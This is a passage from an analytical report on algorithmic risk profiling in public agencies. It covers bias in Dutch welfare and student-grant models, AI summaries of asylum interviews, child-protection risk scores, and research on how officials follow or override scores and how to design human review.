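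An audit of the software alone would have found a ratio of 2.0 and missed most of the problem, so an agency needs to count who remains after each step. Privacy law often prevents agencies from recording ethnicity, but they can still look for disparities using other characteristics. Holstege and colleagues used a tool that clusters people by these characteristics and flags a cluster with an unusual share of high-risk labels. In DUO's data it flagged a cluster with many vocational students living near their parents, and the national statistics confirmed that the profile disadvantaged students with a non-European background. Experts still have to judge whether such a difference is discrimination.

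Since June 2026 Dutch agencies have also had a voluntary guideline from the standards body NEN, which covers simple rule-based profiles like DUO's as well as machine learning. TNO, which helped write the guideline, says one of its minimum checks is that if 10% of the population has a migration background, roughly 10% of the people selected should too. The agency must justify a large deviation or revise its approach.

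### Rotterdam and Amsterdam: finding out before and after

Rotterdam used its machine-learning model on welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and describes how small errors by people the model had flagged led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or the loss of the benefit. The journalists' 2023 investigation found that the model was biased against groups including women, parents and people whose first language wasn't Dutch. The city told them it had never tested for this bias, and has since suspended the system.

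Amsterdam did run such tests, and had to decide what to count as fair. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the city's original model:

| Measure | Applicants without Dutch nationality | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
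| Flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three rows suggest bias against applicants without Dutch nationality, and the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants. No adjustment could have made the two groups equal in all four rows. The figures imply that about 60% of the applicants without Dutch nationality were labelled investigation-worthy, compared with 47% of the Dutch. Suppose the city had wrongly flagged 15% of each group. A smaller share of the applicants without Dutch nationality needed no investigation, so those who needed none would still have been wrongly flagged at a higher rate than their Dutch counterparts. The labels came from human investigators, so the gap between 60% and 47% may partly reflect whom they tended to suspect.

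The city chose to equalise the second row, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. In the training data, its developers gave less weight to investigation-worthy applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one, and did the reverse for applicants who needed no investigation. In tests, this removed most of the gap in wrong flags. But the gap in the last row grew, and so did one the city had not examined, between full-time parents and other applicants.

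In 2023 the city tried the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, hoping for fewer investigations that found more errors. Instead the model flagged more people for investigation, and its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

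Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low for real applications, which the city could have raised. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance because there were so few applications in each group. The Pulitzer Center article says caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced them, leaving the city with nothing to compare the model's flags against.

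The city ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending about €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on consultants. The Algorithm Register's entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use. It still lists fairer treatment and better selection among the system's advantages, and it does not include the pilot's results.

Amsterdam's Participation Council called for an end to the project in March 2022, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. But Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that when the city stopped the model, it went back to caseworkers whose selections, according to the city's own tests, were also biased against women and Dutch nationals. Both have a point, since stopping the model protected applicants from its bias but did nothing about the caseworkers' bias.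 The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff.

Amnesty International wants a ban on risk profiling unless an agency can guarantee that it doesn't discriminate. Amsterdam's tests suggest that few agencies could give that guarantee, whether software or officials make the selection.

### What selection costs people

Being selected for investigation affects people before any official decides their case. Amsterdam's investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes, sometimes unannounced, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. DUO's inspectors also questioned neighbours. The childcare benefits model did the most immediate damage, because the authorities suspended benefits once it had selected a parent.

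In the example with 100,000 claimants, the agency checks 9,800 correctly paid people to find 1,200 overpayments. If each check delays a payment by three weeks, these people wait more than 29,000 weeks in total, even if an official then decides every case correctly. The agency may also check the same people year after year, because a feature such as having received benefits before is permanent.

An agency can reduce this burden by starting with the least intrusive check. It might compare the file with other registers, then phone the claimant, and send an inspector only if a specific question remains. It should also keep paying while it checks, since a flag that stops someone's income may count as a decision under the SCHUFA judgment.

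### Random cases on the list

If the list contains only flagged cases, officials know that the software flagged everyone on it. If the agency adds 1,000 people drawn at random from the 89,000 without a flag, and doesn't tell officials which ones they are, being on the list is weaker evidence, and officials have to find reasons for their decisions in the file.

The random cases also show how easily officials find fault. If they report irregularities in 25% of the flagged files and 20% of the random ones, the model has done only slightly better than random selection. A comparison like this could have shown the Dutch tax authorities how many ordinary families had a signature missing from their paperwork.

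As with tax returns, random cases also show what the flags miss. In the example, about nine of the 1,000 would be overpaid, which suggests about 800 overpaid claimants among all those not flagged, although the true number could plausibly be between about 370 and 1,500. Developers can also use the results as labels that don't depend on whom officials suspected in the past.

Checking whether the model misses more people in one group than another takes a much larger sample. If a group makes up a tenth of claimants, the 1,000 random cases will include about 100 of its members and perhaps one overpayment. An agency would have to combine several years of results or draw extra cases from small groups, which it can do only if it knows who belongs to them.

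Random checks burden people who have given no cause for suspicion, so there is even more reason to check them gently. Random selection does spread this burden evenly. DUO went further in 2023 and selected everyone it checked at random, but an agency that does this loses whatever the profile adds. In the example, it would find 220 overpayments instead of 1,200.

Hiding the reason for selection also leaves officials with less guidance on where to look and how thoroughly. An agency can address this by requiring the same initial examination of every file, then revealing the flag and the reasons for it after the official has recorded a first view.

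### Case summaries and draft decisions

Software can also give an official a text, since language models can condense a long interview into a page or two or draft the decision. Even without a score, such a text steers the official by including some facts and leaving out others. The model selects these facts anew in each case, and the people who write its instructions influence the selection.

Between May and October 2024, Britain's Home Office ran two eight-week pilots of a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials who had a summary spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing the transcript than colleagues without a summary. A check on a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups.

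Specialists read every summary before the officials did and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot didn't test whether officials would have noticed these errors themselves. Even after this check, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, though that was only about six of the 26 people who answered the survey. The officials interviewed said the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people are poor judges of what influences them.

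Omissions are especially hard to catch. An official may notice a date that doesn't fit, but if the summary leaves out an arrest, nothing on the page looks wrong.

The errors may also fall unevenly. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a critical paper from the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, notes that nobody knows how the errors were distributed by nationality, language or complexity. An overall error rate of 9% could mean 5% for nine-tenths of claimants and 45% for the rest. The Home Office acknowledges that the pilot was too small to test fully for differences between groups.

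In April 2026 the minister Alex Norris told Parliament that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). This is true in that the tool doesn't recommend an outcome. But EIN, a British immigration law website, reports a legal opinion that such tools create new text for the official to consider, whereas an index would only organise what the claimant said.

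Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, and a newer one would probably make fewer errors. Officials would then see errors less often, and people tend to miss what they rarely see. A new pilot should therefore include practice cases whose summaries contain known errors, to measure how many of those errors officials catch.

Draft decisions leave even less for the official to do. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, Pasquale (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have a language model draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. The model would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend an outcome with reasons. A referee would sign the draft or revise it. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes, which is hardly enough to read the transcript. If the referee disagreed with the draft, the department would investigate the discrepancy,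 so disagreeing would take more work than signing. Experts warned that a court could not substitute its own judgement for the referee's, so mistakes could also be hard to undo.

Pasquale argues that officials should do the reasoning themselves, and cites the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*. In that case, a minister had to consider submissions about a site that Aboriginal women held sacred, but relied on a summary. Justice Kiefel wrote that "a mere summary of them cannot suffice", because the minister would then be considering someone else's view of the submissions.

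The decision in that case depended on a statute that required the minister to consider the submissions personally, so it doesn't settle what a benefits officer must read. Pasquale also accepts that a minister with more than 700 pages of submissions need not read every page, as long as the minister considers the arguments that could decide the case. A summary can help an official find those arguments if it shows where they are. The Home Office's pilot tool did not, because its designers left out references to the transcript to keep it simple.

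## How officials use risk profiles in practice

Even an agency that builds a risk profile carefully may not know how its officials will use it. Lawmakers worry most about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Officials may also follow the output mainly when it matches what they already believe, which researchers call selective adherence, or ignore it altogether. Researchers have found all three responses, and comparing the settings they studied helps explain why officials respond differently.

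### Three teachers and a score

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested both biases in the Netherlands in 2020 and 2021. Participants imagined sitting on a high school's board and deciding which of three new teachers to let go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Half read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

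The score and the written evaluation always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, had a good or mixed evaluation, while a colleague with a higher score had a bad one. If people defer to machines, they would dismiss the lowest-scoring teacher more often when the score comes from an algorithm.

In the first study, 605 members of the public were about as likely to follow the algorithm's score (11.5%) as the consultants' (11.9%). About four in five dismissed the teacher with the bad written evaluation. A second study, with 904 people, gave much the same result. Members of the public are relevant participants because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers.

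The third study involved 1,345 civil servants and took place in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. When the score came from an algorithm, 4.8% followed it, compared with 8.6% when it came from consultants. Many participants brought up the scandal themselves. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies use algorithms, the difference could have been due to chance. The scandal therefore probably explains much of the civil servants' suspicion, which may have faded since.

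These experiments are good evidence that people don't follow a score just because it is said to come from an algorithm, but weak evidence that officials use scores well. The experiment had no correct answer to check participants' decisions against, and if the scores really were 95% accurate, many participants may have dismissed the wrong teacher. Participants also made only one decision each, in an online survey that showed the conflicting evidence side by side in one table. An official who has seen a system get hundreds of cases right, and who has to look for the other evidence, may behave differently. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow as officials gain experience with reliable systems.

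### Advice that fits a stereotype

The second study also tested selective adherence. The teacher with the 4 had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and was called El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, for others. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6% of those who saw the Dutch name dismissed her, compared with 12.3% of those who saw the Moroccan one.

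That difference amounts to about 14 people, and it is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes the direction of the effect in advance. Most of the difference came from participants who believed that consultants had produced the score. In that group, the share who followed the score rose from 6.2% to 12.9% with the Moroccan name, compared with a rise from 10.6% to 11.6% in the algorithm group. The groups are too small to show whether this contrast is real, but the study gives little direct support for the idea that people use an algorithm's advice to act on their prejudices.

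The civil servants showed the reverse pattern, dismissing the teacher less often when the name was Moroccan (5.0%) than when it was Dutch (8.3%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. But the participants belonged to a government-run survey panel, and some may have given the answer they thought looked best.

American experiments on pretrial decisions suggest the opposite. In a 2019 study, Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave laypeople details of real arrests and asked them to predict whether the defendant would reoffend, with or without a risk score. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants followed the score more closely when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one. The participants weren't judges. The experiments also didn't compare the score with advice from a human expert, so the effect may not be specific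 to algorithms.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises a different problem that Green and Chen reported in 2021. Seeing a risk score can change how much weight people give to risk compared with other considerations. For example, a judge deciding whether to release someone before trial has to weigh the danger of a new offence against the harm of locking up someone who has not been convicted. Seeing a score only for the danger may lead the judge to detain more people, even while predicting their behaviour more accurately.

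### Correcting a score without knowing more

In autumn 2021 Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university, to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students saw only short personal profiles of those people, but could take advice from either a statistical model or other people. Sele and Chugunova write in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs) that they chose human estimates that almost matched the model's and told the students that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

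Students who could adjust the model's advice made it less accurate. They changed badly wrong estimates less often, and by less, than slightly wrong ones. They also left the model's advice unchanged more often than nearly identical advice from people, which fits automation bias.

The teacher experiments showed no such deference, perhaps because participants had a written evaluation to compare with the score. The ETH students had nothing comparable, so they could hardly tell which estimates were far off. Most officials know more about their work than a student knows about a stranger's maths, but an official who sees only the data that went into a score is in much the same position as the students.

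Being able to adjust the advice also made students more willing to use the model. They chose it over the human estimates 66% of the time when they had to accept the advice unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. Similarly, people may trust an agency's system more when an official is in charge of it, even if the official has not made it more accurate.

### When the hotline's scores were wrong

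Experienced staff at Allegheny County's child-protection hotline were in a better position. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county introduced in August 2016, scores each report of suspected abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, using county records such as earlier welfare cases and arrests. If the score for a child's predicted risk of entering foster care is 18 or higher, the tool labels the report a "mandatory" investigation. The label is misleading because a worker can still close the report with a supervisor's approval.

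Some families received wrong scores because a fault returned zeros where they had a history, though the errors were often small. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that workers coped better with some of these errors than with others.

Workers caught many of the scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the others. Their extra suspicion seems to have been justified, because investigators later opened a case for more than half of the visited families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other visited families in the same range.

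Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled that way by mistake. Below the highest range, an inflated score made no clear difference to how often they investigated. Missing history may be easier to spot than a subtler mistake, because the worker can see it in the database. Workers may also fear leaving a child in danger more than they fear an unnecessary visit, and closing a mandatory call requires an extra approval.

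The tool influenced which families workers investigated. Before the county began using it, they investigated 58% of the families it would have placed in the mandatory group. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of that group. They still investigated about 45% of all families, roughly as many as the county had staff for. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that workers neither ignored the score nor followed it blindly.

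They credit the workers' access to the call and the original records, and their experience of doing the job without a score. Fewer workers will have that experience as staff turn over. According to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), less experienced hotline workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior staff who had worked without the tool. That could mean newcomers rely on the tool too much, or that veterans undervalue it. Either way, a good result from an agency's first group of users may not hold for the people who replace them.

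### The racial gap in Allegheny County

Following correctly calculated risk scores can still mean investigating one group far more often than another. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared workers' decisions in one county with what would have happened if the county had investigated every case with a high score. They estimated that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points using the scores alone, compared with 9 when workers made the decisions.

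The county then supplied a better dataset, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations. The corrected figures, for calls where workers had a choice, are:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
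| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

If the tool had decided alone, the county would have had to investigate more children in both groups, probably more than it could manage, which accounts for some of the larger gap. But workers also narrowed the gap in relative terms. A Black child was 16% more likely than a white child to face an investigation in practice, compared with 36% under the tool alone.

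The top row shows that workers with the tool left almost the same gap as workers without it. Those with the tool kept it from widening the gap, which matters if the county ever considers automating the decision, but these figures give little reason to think the tool made their decisions more equal.

Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed the workers, who gathered information and made a recommendation before running the tool. Workers considered the whole referral and allowed for what they saw as the tool's limitations. The tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care or whether someone will report the family again, but the workers weren't trying to predict these outcomes, so comparisons of accuracy are hard to interpret. The tool predicted them more accurately than the workers in the original data, by 51.0% to 46.5%, but less accurately in the corrected data, by 48.4% to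 50.4%.

In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) used a longer run of records, from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool was introduced, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The researchers estimate that the tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals from home within three months by 1.7 points, or about half. However, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova), a later version of the study of the data fault, found that the tool had not changed the disparities.

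The studies used different periods and methods, and it is unclear whether the tool narrowed the gap at all. Two of the three researchers who produced the favourable estimate also helped develop the tool, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Rittenhouse and colleagues found the improvement mainly in cases with the highest scores, where the tool makes investigation the default. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that investigations in this group rose slightly more for white children than for Black children. The default may therefore have led workers to investigate high-risk white families they would previously have passed over. If so, limiting workers' discretion made their decisions more equal, although that discretion also offset some of the tool's larger disparity.

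A bail reform in Kentucky gave judges a default recommendation based on the defendant's risk score. Alex Albright's study, which Lee and colleagues summarise, found that judges overrode the recommendation and imposed harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Suppose the default is release without bail for 100 Black and 100 white defendants, but judges require bail from 20 of the Black defendants and 10 of the white defendants. Twice as many Black defendants then have to pay for their release, despite the same recommendation.

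Differences between counties, as well as individual prejudice, could have caused the gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. White defendants could therefore gain more from the reform even if each judge treated defendants of all races alike. An agency would miss this if it only compared decisions made by the same official.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

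The Allegheny studies compare time periods or hypothetical policies, so something other than the tool may explain their results. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool, covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. They could look up the tool's score for a random half of households, but not for the rest. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again.

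The score estimated how likely the agency was to place a child in foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, 15 meant 14%, and 20, the highest, meant 48%. The teams discussed the 1-to-20 score but apparently never the percentages, so they could easily have overlooked that most children with the highest score would probably stay at home.

Grimon and Mills measured success with hospital records rather than foster care placements, because the agency itself decides who enters foster care. Children whose teams could see a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Their combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower, which is about a ninth of the difference between children whom the agency later removed from home and those it did not. If the tool had no effect, a difference in the index of at least 0.05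 standard deviations, in either direction, would occur by chance in about one in 22 trials.

The teams got this result by making different choices about which families to investigate, not by investigating more families or more children with high scores. The tool relied mainly on a family's past contact with child protection and had no access to the new allegation. A child with no history could therefore get a low score despite a clear report of sexual abuse, which the law required the county to investigate. Old cases could also give a child a high score when the new report didn't amount to abuse or neglect.

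Notes from the meetings suggest that the score saved workers some of the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could pay more attention to the allegation and to recent changes. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills also estimate that forcing teams to investigate every child above a certain score would have produced worse results. This estimate relies on simulation because the county could not legally or practically let the tool decide for real children.

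The trial is the strongest evidence here that officials can use a risk score without automatically following it, but it has limits. The tool's developer led the wider research programme that included the trial. The county was wealthier than average, and only about 4% of the children were Black. Teams investigated low-scoring Black children less often when they could see the score, but the estimated reduction in unequal harm between groups could be due to chance.

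How the county introduced the tool may matter as much as the model. Teams heard the allegation before they looked at the score. They had practised on examples where following the score would have been a mistake, and nobody penalised them for disregarding it. They looked up the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

### Officials who barely respond

Some officials who see a risk score decide much as they would have without it. Lee and colleagues report that Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomly varied whether a court received a pretrial risk assessment and found little overall effect on decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. Grimon and Mills point out that this trial evaluated only one judge. It therefore can't show how judges in general respond.

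Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied how judges in Virginia used risk scores in felony sentencing. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The tool did not bring the public safety improvements its designers had expected.

Kentucky had a similar experience after it made pretrial risk assessment compulsory in 2011. More defendants went free before trial, but most of the increase disappeared within a few years, according to an earlier study by Stevenson that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe. An agency that evaluates a tool only in its first months may mistake early enthusiasm for a lasting effect.

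Lee and colleagues ran a narrower test at a selective American university. Its admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 with each application, based on how the university had treated past applicants. The researchers trained two models on slightly different years of data. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the officers saw the score from one of the two models, selected at random.

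If officers relied heavily on the score, they should have admitted applicants more often when they were randomly shown the higher of the two models' scores. The probability of admission rose by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the arbitrary choice between two defensible models had little or no visible effect on who was admitted.

An effect described as "little or no" could still matter to applicants here. The data are compatible with an effect of about one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point increase would mean about a quarter more admissions.

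The experiment also doesn't show whether officers ignored the scores or used them sensibly, allowing for some imprecision. Every application came with a score, so there is no way to measure whether having one changed the officers' decisions. Officers read recommendation letters that the models didn't use, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention. A benefit office that presents a score as a recommendation, and gives the official little else to read, shouldn't expect the same independence.

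### What it costs to disagree

An official who disagrees with a score still needs somewhere to send the case. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) studied this in *Budgeting Discretion*, using records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assigned households either to an emergency shelter or to transitional housing, which offers more stability but has few places.

The researchers treat a caseworker's overrides as limited, because places run out or managers start asking questions. Let *V*(*t*, *k*) be the total benefit the caseworker can expect with *t* decisions and *k* overrides left. Using an override now makes sense if the gain is at least *V*(*t* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*t* − 1, *k* − 1), the value of having that override available later.

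Suppose a caseworker has two decisions and one override left. An override would help in half of all decisions, and when it helps, it adds an average of 10 weeks in stable housing. Saving the override for the second decision is worth 5 weeks on average, so the caseworker should use it on the first decision only for a gain of at least 5 weeks. If every useful override gains about 10 weeks, the caseworker should use it at the first opportunity. But if 95% of useful overrides gain 2 weeks and the other 5% gain 162, the average is still 10, and the caseworker should usually wait.

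In this model, how often officials override the software depends on how unevenly the gains are spread, not on how large they are. Doubling all the gains would leave the override rate unchanged because it would also double the value of waiting. A low override rate could therefore mean that officials are saving their objections for exceptional cases, rather than that they agree with the software or have stopped reading.

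Pokharel and colleagues reconstructed a usual rule from caseworkers' past decisions and counted departures from it as overrides. The caseworkers never saw a recommendation from the researchers' algorithm. They shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when places there became free, and overrode less when it was congested. Overrides also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. These patterns fit the model, but staffing and intake schedules could also explain the timing.

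Even so, the result is a reason for caution when interpreting override rates. If officials depart from a score less often in a busy month, it may be because they had no alternatives left, rather than because the software improved.

### Who defers and who resists

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest once one looks at what each group of people had to work with:

| People | Evidence beyond the score | Obstacle to departing from it | Result |
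|---|---|---|---|
| ETH students | Only short profiles | None | Made the estimates worse |
| Participants choosing a teacher | A written evaluation | None | Mostly rejected the score |
| Allegheny hotline workers | The allegation and original records | A supervisor's approval for the highest scores | Caught many scores that were too low, fewer that were too high |
| Colorado teams | The allegation and original records | None | Fewer child injuries |
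| Admissions officers | Recommendation letters | None | Little response to which score they saw |

Independent evidence seems to matter most. Officials who know something a score leaves out can correct it, but otherwise they have to guess. Lee and colleagues report that college advisers in a programme at Georgia State University plausibly used information from outside the algorithm to choose about two-thirds of their interventions. More information helps less if officials don't know what to check it against. The Dutch officials who checked childcare benefits could ask parents for more documents, but nobody told them why a parent had scored so high, so they couldn't tell whether the documents settled the concern behind the score.

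Professional standing probably also helps officials override a score. Judges are used to making the final decision, and experienced admissions officers work in an institution that expects them to exercise judgement. A new hotline worker has less authority and experience to draw on when disagreeing with the score. But the Kentucky bail decisions suggest that standing makes bad overrides easier as well as good ones, and no study here varied standing separately from experience or the kind of decision.

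According to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people tend to rely more on software when a task is complicated or time is short. The Colorado teams had only minutes per case, yet they did best on the complicated ones. A score that replaces a tedious search may free an official to think, but probably not if the official also has a target of 400 files a day.

How much officials defer to an algorithm may also depend on whether the task is a diagnosis or a forecast. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias comes from cockpits, control rooms and medical diagnosis, where an answer already exists and a good machine usually finds it. Researchers have mostly found people rejecting algorithms when the task is to forecast someone's behaviour, because every forecaster makes visible mistakes. Child protection and bail decisions involve forecasts, while detecting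 benefit fraud is closer to diagnosis, since a claimant either has an undeclared income or doesn't. The relatively encouraging findings from hotlines and courts may therefore understate how much officials in a fraud department would defer.

Whether an override does good or harm also depends on what the decision is for. The Allegheny workers who investigated families with mistakenly low scores were correcting scores that were wrong by the tool's own standard. When Virginia's judges gave young defendants shorter sentences, they may have agreed that the defendants were likely to reoffend but thought a long sentence undeserved at that age. Some of those decisions would count as mistakes if judged only by later offences, but the risk score does not measure what sentence a defendant deserves.

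## Arranging and testing the human review

The child-protection workers in Allegheny County and Colorado knew things about families that the score left out. Other agencies can try to give their officials similar conditions, and two data protection authorities have published advice on how. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) as a consultation draft in March and in final form in July. It consists largely of questions for the people who design a review, such as whether officials face negative consequences when they go against the algorithm. The French authority published Barot's literature review in October 2024.

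Both texts offer little evidence that their measures work in a government office. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a guide by two American advocacy groups to overseeing AI in public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) admit that research gives no concrete answer about which techniques suit benefits programs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most work on oversight as conceptual or based on artificial laboratory tasks. An agency should therefore try these measures and test whether they helped.

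### Judging the case first

An official who sees the score first may treat it as an anchor and adjust too little from it. Barot compares five ways of combining an official with a system and prefers two. In one, the official forms a view before seeing the system's suggestion. In the other, the official and the system decide independently and a third person settles any disagreement, ideally without knowing which answer came from the machine. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite some experimental support for having people judge first, a 2024 study by Ujué Agudo and colleagues in which wrong advice did less damage when people received it after making their own judgement.

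The drawback is that the official now has an opinion to defend. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 trials in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Participants switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least sure of their own, but only 36% of the time when they were most sure. Confidence still made a difference after the researchers controlled for whether the person and the AI were right. The study had only 27 participants, but the heart-sound experiment had a similar result, with people who had to answer first doing worse once the AI had broken down. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding the AI's output until an accountant has recorded an estimate, but calls it an open question whether this reduces harmful reliance or entrenches a wrong first view.

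Even if a recorded first view doesn't improve the decision, it lets the agency measure how much the score influenced it. Psychologists use a ratio called the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

The weight an official gives to the software's advice ranges from 0, if the official ignores it, to 1, if the official adopts its figure. If the official puts a risk at 20%, the software says 40% and the official settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average. In their own experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the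 expert's own earlier one. It improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice led experts to change a correct assessment.

An official with 67 seconds per file can't write down a first view of each one. Doing so is more practical for assessors, and an agency that finds it too slow could require it for a random sample of cases.

### Showing reasons and training officials

A risk score of 0.5 means little to an official who doesn't know what produced it or what scores other people get. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also warns that a score shown in red can suggest fraud where there is none. It suggests varying the output to keep officials from slipping into a routine, for example by sometimes naming a specific risk, such as burglary or vandalism, instead of giving a general score. It concedes that a different presentation may change the decision. Two people with the same record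 could then get different results because the output was presented differently, so an agency should test this on old files before using it on live ones.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want officials to see the original data, the factors behind the result and how confident the software is. The original data are the safest to show, since they let an official spot a misplaced comma in someone's income. Explanations and confidence figures can mislead. Barot describes a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues in which a model often chose the right diagnosis but misread the medical image and gave faulty reasoning. Models have improved greatly since then, but an agency still needs to check the one it uses. If the software reports 90% confidence in 1,000 cases and is right in only 700 of them, showing the figure will make officials too trusting.

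The evidence on training is limited but encouraging. In a 2022 experiment that Barot reports, Mozannar and colleagues showed people typical examples of when an AI system was confident and right, confident and wrong, or unsure. With feedback on these examples, people got better at deciding when to leave a question to the system, though the questions were about short texts rather than benefit claims. An agency could build a similar course from its own past errors.

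The Dutch authority lists things officials should know after training, including which inputs matter most, how often the algorithm makes mistakes and which groups it flags more often. An agency can test this knowledge, but officials who pass may still miss errors. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say it isn't clear what training should look like.

### Time and written reasons

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives no standard time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision, and research hasn't established one either. Rosbach and colleagues put experts under time pressure for half the images. The experts didn't abandon correct assessments for wrong advice more often, but when they did, their final assessments were further from the correct answer. Rosbach and colleagues also review earlier studies, which had conflicting results on whether people rely more or less on automation under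 time pressure. An agency could give officials test files with a limit of two, five or ten minutes to see at what point extra time stops helping them find errors.

When cases arrive faster than officials can review them, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest presuming in the applicant's favour. This protects people from delay but results in some wrong payments.

Many agencies ask for a written reason only when an official departs from the software's recommendation, which makes agreeing easier. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this effect by treating a recommendation as also being a default that is burdensome to depart from. The Dutch authority expects officials to be able to justify accepting a result as well as rejecting it. Requiring a short reason in both cases removes the difference in effort.

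Neither authority cites a study showing that two-sided reasons improve decisions, and they could fail if officials paste "score consistent with file" into every case. A request for one fact from the file that the score didn't use, or a statement that there was none, would be harder to answer without thinking.

The notes also help an agency prove that the review took place. According to Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, the privacy authority was concerned that meaningful human intervention didn't always follow a risk selection, or that the administration couldn't yet demonstrate that it did. In a letter asking for a plan, the authority set the condition that a risk selection may have significant consequences only after such intervention (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025).

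### Second readers and safe disagreement

Two officials who each catch 60% of errors would catch 84% between them if their misses were independent, because both would miss only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If they miss the same errors, for example because a payslip isn't in the file, the second official adds nothing. A second official who sees the first one's decision also tends to be biased toward it.

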